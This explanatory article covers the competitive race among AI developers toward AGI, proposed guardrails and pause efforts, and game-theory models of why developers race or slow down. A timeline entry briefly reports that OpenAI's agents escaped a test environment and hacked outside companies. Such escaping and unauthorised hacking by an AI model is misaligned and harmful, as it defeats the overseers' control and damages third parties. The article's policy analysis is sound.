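# Racing to AGI with guardrails: competition between AI developers, early AI agents as precedents, and ways to keep safety commitments

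## What does it mean to race to AGI with guardrails?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. A handful of companies are competing to build it, including OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The people who run them expect great benefits from AGI but also fear it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also warned of AI systems escaping human control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption, and wrote that commercial competition can make all of these worse.

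Racing to AGI with guardrails is the idea that companies can keep competing to build it as long as rules limit the danger. A guardrail is any rule that limits how companies build or use AI. It may govern their conduct, their product releases or how fast they progress. Much of the argument in 2026 is about whether guardrails that don't limit speed are enough.

### The finishing line

The best-known definition of AGI is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", from the Charter that sets out OpenAI's principles. This definition compares AI with human workers and requires it to work largely on its own, so a program that did accounting better than any accountant but needed one to guide each step would not qualify.

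*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by cognitive ability instead, as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this testable, the paper derives ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that underlies most modern intelligence tests. The ten include general knowledge, reasoning, working memory and speed. Evaluators adapt the tests that psychologists give to people, each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% is AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. Newer models have since overtaken both, but the method still works as a definition.

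A system could meet one definition and fail the other. Hendrycks and colleagues say they mean human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI. A system that forgot each day's work by the next morning would fail their test but might still take over much of an office's work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that their definition leaves out independent action and does not settle whether performing when prompted by a person is enough. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects humans as the standard, arguing that human cognition is not general either, and prefers to measure how quickly a system adapts to new tasks.

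OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites a clause in the company's Charter about helping other organisations with safety, instead of racing them, in the late stage of AGI development. Someone has to decide when that stage has begun, and there is no agreed test for it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, its leaders and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, spoke openly of AGI's arrival, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The lack of an agreed test matters to anyone writing rules, because a guardrail that took effect "at AGI" would first lead to a dispute over whether it applied.

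### The runners

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. A company can gain or lose this status as its models become more or less capable relative to others. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model is not a frontier developer, however many customers it has.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on the world with little supervision. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 such systems as they stood at the end of 2025, uses four traits to pick them out:

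- Autonomy: the system operates with minimal human oversight.
- Goal complexity: it plans towards a high-level objective and breaks it into subgoals. The survey's threshold is three or more uses of a tool without help.
- Environmental interaction: it acts directly through tools and software interfaces, with the power to change things as well as read them.
- Generality: it copes with vague instructions and adapts to new tasks.

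A chatbot that lists flights to Lisbon has little of this, while software that is told to "sort out my trip" and then compares flights, books one and moves the clashing meeting has all four. Agents also write software, including for the companies that make them. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its own successors, is a large part of why speed became such an issue in 2026.

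Competition between AI developers becomes a race when finishing first brings a large reward, so each developer gains by moving faster, whatever the others do. Axios compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, because AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but a company or country that slows down alone risks losing. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, defend competition in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing that it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

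### Three kinds of guardrail

Rules on conduct govern how a developer works, including which tests it runs, what it monitors and whom it lets in to audit. In the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, for example, six companies accepted internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

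Conditions on release let a developer train a model but not release it to the public until the model, or the world, is ready. Claude Mythos shows why such conditions arise. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that this model, then unreleased, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios, the news pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper.

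Some guardrails limit how fast AI capabilities grow. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how much more capable than people superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may become. The limits could loosen over time, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the proposal did not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what the consequence would be for breaking the rule.

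Rules on conduct need not slow the race to AGI, because a company can meet them by paying for more testers, better monitoring software and an on-site auditor. A limit on speed delays AGI by design. Conditions on release fall somewhere in between. They delay customers and income, which makes rushing somewhat less profitable, but a developer can still use the unreleased model in-house, including to build the next one. Shortly after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI disclosed that it already had a stronger model it had not released, so the public product is a poor guide to how far developers have got.

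In practice, the categories overlap. A testing requirement is a rule on conduct, but it can also limit speed, depending on what it requires when a model fails. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, would have frontier developers pause when tests find dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that developers should pause in that case, if the capabilities were dangerous enough. Such a rule slows developers a great deal, but only once tests find dangerous capabilities.

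Limits on the speed of AI development also require a way to measure it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Stanciuc (2026) covered his proposal in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, a week before Altman and Brockman took it up. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the proposal but pointed out that the score reflects only the first stage of training. It does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit and still use reinforcement learning to make its models more capable.

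### Two claims to test

The phrase "race with guardrails" implies that rivals can compete hard while rules keep the danger acceptable. Amodei's version is the "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety and copy one another's good practice. There is no agreement on what "acceptable" means. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked for systems that are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In a post quoted by Axios, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at above 10%. Audits alone will not close the gap between that estimate and the letter's standard. Two narrower things are easier to check: whether companies keep to their rules when doing so is expensive, and whether safety work advances as fast as capability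 does.

The other claim is that early agents set precedents, so what they are allowed to do becomes the later rule. Jack Clark (2018), then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, made an early version of this claim to the US House of Representatives. He argued that if researchers, companies and policymakers deliberately settled on norms for AI, those norms could become "templates for law". Clark meant this as encouragement, but habits that nobody chose deliberately can also set precedents, and the developers' own method makes such habits likely. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defends iterative deployment, which means releasing systems into the world and learning from what happens. Meanwhile, users and other businesses adjust to whatever the company has released. At the end of 2025, agents were already browsing other people's websites, but according to the AI Agent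 Index, how they should behave there was still an open question.

Either claim could be true without the other. If early habits and speed both matter, the race does harm that audits of individual models would miss, because a company in a hurry is also choosing defaults that everyone may have to accept.

### Four positions

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, gave the reason most often heard in Washington for pressing ahead: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His argument is only against limits on speed, so someone who accepts it could still accept audits.

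Racing to AGI with guardrails means competing to build it under safety rules. President Donald Trump signed the White House accord with the companies, called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball accordingly describes the United States as sticking to self-regulation.

Amodei wants developers to slow the growth of capabilities enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training or technical progress. Outside the industry, a movement called Team Human demands an international agreement to slow AI down, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

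Some people want to stop the race. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a Statement on Superintelligence in 2025 that has more than 134,000 signatures. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and strong public support. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a forced pause and for making the most advanced AI illegal.

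The four positions overlap. Amodei signed the White House accord seventeen days after publishing the case for pacing, and Brockman signed it two months before co-writing the proposal for limits. Someone who wants a speed limit can also want audits. The main disagreement between racing under rules and pacing is over whether safety work lacks effort or time. Money and conduct rules can supply more effort at full speed, but they can't supply more time. Pachocki thinks time is what's missing, and wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". His view carries some weight because he is the chief scientist of a company that profits from speed. David Sacks, a former Trump official, is suspicious of the companies' motives. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he dared OpenAI and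 Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the whole thing would look like a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

### From the pause letter to pacing

Calls for a speed limit on AI development predate most of the agents it would now cover. On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that has since gathered 31,810 signatures. The signatories called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The signatories were therefore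 asking for a limit on speed to allow time to develop rules on conduct. The letter also quoted OpenAI's earlier statement that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use, and said that point had come.

The pause did not happen. *Coordinated Pausing* notes that such calls were not tied to tests for dangerous capabilities, so nothing a model did would have started or ended the pause. Amodei objects that people could not have learned much about controlling strong models from the weak ones of 2023, and compares trying to do so to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, Amodei thought that models had become worth studying and that extra time to study them would be valuable.

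More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers took up the theme in July 2026, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked for less than the 2023 signatories had. They wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the statement, which includes the phrase "the option to buy time". Within four months, the heads of OpenAI were proposing actual limits.

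- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter.
- Autumn 2025: The same institute calls for a prohibition on superintelligence.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic reveals the hacking abilities of its unreleased model Claude Mythos.
- 4 June 2026: Anthropic becomes, according to Axios, the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face.
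- 28 July 2026: Employees of the leading developers publish "Pacing the Frontier".
- 12 September 2026: Amodei publishes a plan for pacing. Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorse its direction the same day.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and six companies sign the White House accord, which contains no limit on speed.
- 30 November 2026: Altman and Brockman propose shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.
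- 4 December 2026: Kaplan publishes Anthropic's figures on OpenAI's proposed measure, sets out its drawbacks and offers to work on shared ones.

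## Why do developers who fear the outcome still race?

Suppose two companies, A and B, can each race to AGI or hold back. In this table, 4 is a company's best outcome and 1 its worst, and A's number comes first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer B holds back, developer A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Axios saw this prisoner's dilemma in the AI industry. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a similar table, in which only the order of the numbers matters, to show how supporters of racing see the case for it. The paper rejects that case, arguing in part that racing makes an opponent more likely to race as well.

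Real developers can choose how fast to go, and there are more than two of them. The table also leaves out what worries them most, a catastrophe that hits everyone. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post, includes that risk. If neither company builds AGI, both get 0. If one builds it, a catastrophe follows with probability p and both get −D; otherwise the builder gets W. The expected payoff from building alone is then (1 − p)W − pD, which falls below 0 once p exceeds W/(W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. According to the post, Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so on those values each should prefer to hold back as long as the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others.

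Doubt that a rival will hold back is enough to keep a developer racing. If developer B is building anyway, developer A faces the same chance of catastrophe whether or not it builds, so holding back only gives up its chance of winning. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds something similar for two countries. When the perceived risk outweighs the advantage of being first, cooperation becomes more stable, but the countries may still accelerate.

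### A close rival makes safety expensive

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, c, which measures how quickly it could build AI without precautions, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

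Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e (enmity) measures how much the team minds a rival's win. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that every team knows everyone's capability. The leader is ahead of the second team by a lead of Δ and picks safety s. To overtake, the second team must set its own safety below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth just under s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader succeeds with probability s. Overtaking pays if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which rearranges to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of

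s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader settles on safety of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.6, the second team could win with safety just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.4 to the second team, compared with 0.3 for staying behind. When the leader chooses 0.4, overtaking and staying behind are both worth about 0.2, so the second team gains nothing by cutting its precautions further. If enmity is 1 and the lead is still 0.2, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With a lead of 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can be completely safe.

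The leader in the first example would like to be safer. It accepts a 60% risk of disaster, even after counting disaster as the worst outcome, because more caution would let someone else win the race.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge to give away part of the prize. If the winner donates half of the prize to causes that every team values as highly as its own success, the effective enmity halves. In the first example, this lowers the risk from 60% to 20%.

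Armstrong and colleagues also find that knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous, which is awkward for anyone who favours transparency. With two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 0.5, the average risk is 83% if everyone's capability is public, but 75% if no team knows any capability, even its own. A team that can't see a rival close behind has less reason to react to it. The model leaves out a drawback of secrecy, which is that it can undermine the trust an agreement needs. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

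### Would fewer companies help?

When all teams' capabilities are public, extra teams increase the danger in the Armstrong model because they shrink the expected lead. If there are n teams and μ is the highest possible capability, the average lead is μ/(n + 1). As long as μ is no greater than the enmity e, the average risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). In the example with enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 83% to 92%. But more teams can make the race safer if skill matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team, the kind that takes risks, is then less likely to win.

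Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors make the race more dangerous, but through a different mechanism. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed.

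*Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026), which presents an earlier version of the model, describes two opposing effects of adding a rival. Each firm has less influence over who wins, which weakens its incentive to hurry. But the risk of catastrophe depends on how the winner balanced speed and safety, so a firm suffers from its own haste only if it wins. With more rivals it wins less often, which gives it less reason to be careful. The second effect is stronger, so the industry speeds up and catastrophe becomes more likely.

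Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, beyond a critical number of firms, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number, however, firms put some of the extra resources into safety and the risk of doom falls, while above it the risk rises. A cap on computing power could therefore raise that risk if there are only a few developers. According to an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see merit in a government-backed AI project that puts safety before speed, because private rivals would respond by becoming more cautious.

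It isn't clear whether today's handful of frontier developers is above or below the critical size. If their leaders thought AGI was a bad bet for their own companies, the group would be above it, and limits on resources would reduce the danger. Amodei's hopes for medicine suggest that at least one leader thinks the bet is good.

The case for having fewer companies is also weaker than the case that rivalry is dangerous. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) studies a race in which disaster strikes if the players' activity passes an unknown threshold. In this race, having at least two competitors creates the danger, but adding more makes them less reckless. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can make firms release AI too early, especially if their technologies are alike, but can also make them delay too long while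 they wait to learn from a rival's experiment. Merging developers would also concentrate power, which Altman and Brockman say competition helps to prevent.

### Racing at an expected loss

In the Harris School's account, Dziuda explains that firms that expect to lose from AGI stay in the race, when they would normally drop out, because a catastrophe would hit them either way, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Bueno de Mesquita adds that this gives companies a selfish reason to ask for rules that bind everyone, since common limits would relieve the pressure to cut safety. This is a more charitable explanation of companies' calls for regulation than David Sacks's suspicion of regulatory capture, though both could be true of the same company.

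*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses simple algebra to show how the catastrophe drops out of the decision to deploy. Two players can deploy AGI, which is worth V to the first to deploy and nothing to the other. Deployment costs I and, with probability p, leads to a catastrophe in which each player loses D.

- Going first is worth (1 − p)V − pD − I.
- Coming second is worth −pD.

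Subtracting the second from the first leaves (1 − p)V − I. The term pD cancels because a player suffers the catastrophe in either position. Going first is therefore better whenever V exceeds I/(1 − p), however bad D is.

Suppose deployment costs $10 billion and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that would cost each player $100 billion. Going first beats coming second once AGI is worth more than $12.5 billion, but it is profitable only above $37.5 billion. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". At $25 billion, for example, the first player expects to lose $10 billion but deploys anyway, because coming second means an expected loss of $20 billion. If a catastrophe would cost each player $1,000 billion instead, the upper threshold rises to $262.5 billion but the lower one stays at $12.5 billion, so the region widens and neither player becomes more willing to wait.

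For the same reason, Tan doubts that a limited disaster would persuade developers to stop racing. It might raise everyone's estimate of D, but D doesn't affect the choice between finishing first and finishing second.

One way to avoid this result is for both players to wait. Tan compares going first only with coming second, but if neither player deployed, each would get 0, which is better than losing $10 billion. Tan's answer is that the race is already under way, so a player has to assume that its rival will deploy. That fairly describes a company acting alone and shows why each would want the others bound first, but it doesn't show that the companies couldn't agree to stop.

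The other is that D cancels only if AGI is equally dangerous in both players' hands. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has a 20% chance of causing the catastrophe and its rival's has a 30% chance. If D is $100 billion, going first is worth an extra $10 billion to the developer, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If D is $1,000 billion, the premium is $100 billion, so greater fear of the catastrophe makes the developer race harder. Tan finds this reasoning in the stated motives of Amodei, Musk and Altman, though they can't all be the safest. A developer that trusted its rival more than itself would have a reason to wait, and that reason would grow with D, but few people start an AI company believing that a rival would be safer.

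Tan's remedies change the payoffs. A financial penalty that falls only on the company that deploys doesn't cancel out of its decision, but to prevent all deployment that isn't worthwhile for the two players taken together, it would have to be twice the loss that a catastrophe would cause each player. No company could put up that much collateral, and nobody could collect the penalty after such a catastrophe. Tan therefore proposes that companies post money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification. Even a smaller sum would delay deployment somewhat. Sharing the prize would also reduce the incentive to race, because the loser would still get something. In the example, guaranteeing the loser 40% of AGI's value would be enough to delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two players taken together.

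### The price of a month

These models explain why developers race, but not how much faster they go than they would under a shared limit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the difference for an imagined takeoff that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each divide their computing power between serving customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research, which gets a fixed 5%.

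Danger comes from using a powerful model and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both dangers. Developers who slow down therefore know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but they also spend longer at that level. Any catastrophe destroys what all three developers have at stake. If there is no catastrophe, they compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

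Whether a developer should wait depends on what Gan calls the value of a month, the amount by which total danger (the sum of the monthly risks) falls if everyone takes a month longer. A developer that waits a month alone loses about 2.75% of its expected payoff, 0.25% because its reward comes later and 2.5% because a rival is more likely to win. Its wait reduces danger by only a third as much as a wait by all three developers would. So waiting alone is worth it only if the value of a month is at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. If a common rule makes all three wait together, no one falls behind and danger falls by the full amount, so a value of 0.25% is enough.

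Those numbers differ for two reasons. Developers are competing for the prize, and each one, when deciding whether to delay, doesn't count how much its delay would also protect its rivals (the hazard externality).

| Case in Gan's model | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
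| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four developers race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Developers race both because they compete for a prize and because they don't count all of the danger they add. Removing the contest first closes 63 of the 69 percentage points of risk between racing and a common rule. If developers instead first have to count all of the danger they add, they cut research to 3.1% of compute and the risk falls to 33%, even though they still compete for the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for about 65% of the gap. The two causes multiply each other's effects, and neither alone would produce anything like the full race.

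One company's restraint achieves little. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06% of compute, the level under the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve. A rule that delayed everyone by a year would reduce the risk more than one company's near-total halt. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a credible commitment by one firm, because they expect its competitors to slow down in response. In Gan's model, rivals slow down when the prize is large compared with the rest of what they have at stake, but may speed up when it is relatively small.

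More safety work lowers the risk, but by less than it might seem. If every developer raises safety's share of its compute from 5% to 25%, the risk in the race falls from 75% to 53.6%. Under a common rule with the same safety effort, it would be 4.1%. The extra safety makes speed less dangerous, so the developers respond by raising research to 75% of compute, all they have left. Gan therefore concludes that the White House accord's audits may lower the risk but don't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up. The model doesn't cover how well the audits would work.

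Gan also finds that developers would slow to the pace of the common rule if each immediately published all its capability findings. No developer could get ahead, and each one's research would bring AGI, and its danger, closer for everyone. In the Armstrong model, teams take no precautions when none has a lead, because they can still pull ahead by cutting safety, whereas doing so gains them nothing in Gan's shared project. Real open-source releases are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read them too, so they would not remove the race in the same way.

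### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months, the 75% risk and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing developers would spend half of their compute on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that choice. The 69 months, the 5.8% and the 57% follow from those inputs, and none of these figures is a forecast.

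If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule brings it down to 3.8%, so the gap shrinks from 69 points to 21. The contest then explains less than half of the gap on average. Gan notes that the median risk in surveys of AI researchers is 5% to 10%. Below about 12%, impatience and the hazard externality would be enough to make developers spend more than half of their compute on research, even if speed had no effect on who won the prize.

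The length of the takeoff changes the result less. A takeoff that would last 36 months at full speed lasts 84 months under a shared rule, which lowers the risk to 4%. If the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, developers don't settle on spending half of their compute on research, however strong or weak the contest is. If the contest is as strong as before, they race even harder.

In the model, compute doubles every six months whatever the developers do. The common rule is therefore less strange than it looks, because after 69 months of doubling, 0.06% of a developer's compute is more than all the compute it had at the start. But developers would have to keep paying for that growth through almost six years of very slow progress. Gan leaves customer revenue out of their payoffs, so the model can't show whether they could afford it.

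The most important assumption in Gan's model is about how people learn to make AI safe. The model assumes that half of the normal rate of learning comes with time and needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the compute developers put into it, so five times as much safety compute makes learning only about 1.6 times as fast. This is a large part of why extra safety effort does much less than a speed limit in the model. Anyone who thinks safety research mainly lacks money and computing power would expect more from extra effort than Gan does. If safety knowledge didn't accumulate at all, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

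## When would rivals slow down without being forced to?

In Gan's model, developers wait together because a common rule makes them. Some leaders of real AI companies say they would hold back without such a rule if everyone else did. Asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis said "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard. In their September paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down voluntarily.

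### Keeping pace with safety

In the September model, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose its speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold represents how much capability people know how to manage, and it rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

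A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β and development costs nothing, both firms gain when they advance together.

Suppose both firms are exactly at the threshold. If they race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β. If they pace, both advancing at speed g, profits grow at only g(α − β), but nobody is in danger. Racing therefore brings extra growth of (1 − g)(α − β), which the firms must weigh against the hazard λ, the rate at which disaster strikes if they race.

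Now suppose that one firm is slightly ahead and expects its rival to race whatever happens. By slowing to speed g, the leader can keep both firms safe until the rival catches up. This costs it growth of (1 − g)α for as long as it lasts, so slowing down alone is worth it only if λ is higher than that. Racing and pacing can both sustain themselves when

(1 − g)(α − β) ≤ λ ≤ (1 − g)α.

- If the hazard is below this range, the firms race. Either one would gain by breaking away from a shared slower pace.
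- Within the range, each firm races if it expects the other to race, and paces if it expects the other to pace.
- If the hazard is above the range, pacing sustains itself and all-out racing doesn't, because a leader would slow down even against a rival that never did.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the range runs from 0.5 to 1, and the hazard is 0.9. With a discount rate of 3, pacing from a tie is worth 0.4 times a firm's current rate of profit and racing is worth 0.345, so both firms would prefer to pace. But a leader that slowed down alone and then resumed racing would get 0.340, slightly less than if it had never slowed. This is another stag hunt, which fits what Hassabis and Amodei said.

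(The hazard usually changes as the firms move further above the threshold. For λ, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same.)

Pacing requires the leader to let its rival catch up before the two advance together, which few companies would volunteer to do. *The IAEA Solution*, a study of technological competition between great powers, describes a different bargain, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return for the leader's other discoveries. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also hold each other to pacing by threatening to race forever if either one stops pacing. But if capability is already far above the threshold, the leader keeps racing even under the pacing strategy, because safety would take too long to catch up and the systems it had already built would stay dangerous in the meantime.

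The model assumes that firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. That is too pessimistic, since Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. The model also leaves out any prize for reaching AGI first. Such a prize would make firms less willing to give up a lead, so the model is probably too optimistic on this point.

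### Why faster safety progress may not end the race

Faster safety progress (a higher g) makes pacing more attractive because a firm that keeps pace with safety gives up less growth, so both ends of the range fall. But it also makes racing less dangerous, because a firm at full speed pulls away from the threshold more slowly.

Which effect matters more depends on how the hazard changes with distance above the threshold. If the hazard is constant, the range shrinks towards zero as g approaches 1, and any hazard is eventually enough to end all-out racing. If the hazard is proportional to the distance, it shrinks along with the range. In that case, on the profit figures above, racing can sustain itself at any safety speed below 1, as long as each unit of distance adds no more than 4 to the hazard rate. In Fudenberg and Koh's example each unit adds about 6.4, so fast enough safety progress would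 end racing.

A second difficulty is that extra money for safety research could make restraint possible without bringing it about. Faster progress on safety may only move the firms from the region where they must race into the one where they could either race or pace, and each would still race if it expected the other to.

### Does it help to know how far a rival has got?

Rivals may not know how good a developer's unreleased models are. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their analysis as a lag between building a model and deploying it. A firm that breaks from a shared pace can then race unseen during the lag, and its rival responds only after the firm has built a lasting lead.

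Pacing fails with any lag if the hazard is below the range, can survive any lag if the hazard is above it, and survives in between only if the lag is short enough. With the same profit figures and a constant hazard, firms can tolerate a lag about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6, because a secret lead is worth less when racing is more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in revealing internal progress before deployment, for instance through embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access to a developer.

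Armstrong and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

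In both rows, the risk is lowest when teams don't know their own strength. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this was close to reality, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers test their own models constantly, so they can choose only between the last two columns. Of those two, openness raises the risk in the first row and lowers it in the second, where teams mind less about losing and capability matters less.

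The models disagree mainly because only one lets rivals respond to each other over time. In the Armstrong model, each team chooses its precautions once, and then somebody wins. A team that learns of a close rival can react only by cutting safety, and it has no later chance to reward restraint or punish a breach. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep making choices and can respond to each other, so seeing what a rival does makes a threat credible. The hidden information also differs. In the Armstrong model it is how strong a rival is, while in Fudenberg and Koh's it is whether the rival has kept to the agreed pace.

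Openness can backfire even when firms can respond to each other. *Racing to Ruin* models firms that can't start again once they stop, each suspecting that its rival may be the kind that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh find that if trust is low, both firms race until disaster. At middling levels of trust, they might stop at once or race to disaster. In that middle range, better monitoring can make things worse before it makes them better, because a firm that would quickly see its rival stop has a reason to wait and stop second. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is fast enough. With very slow detection, even firms that trust each other fully can keep racing indefinitely.

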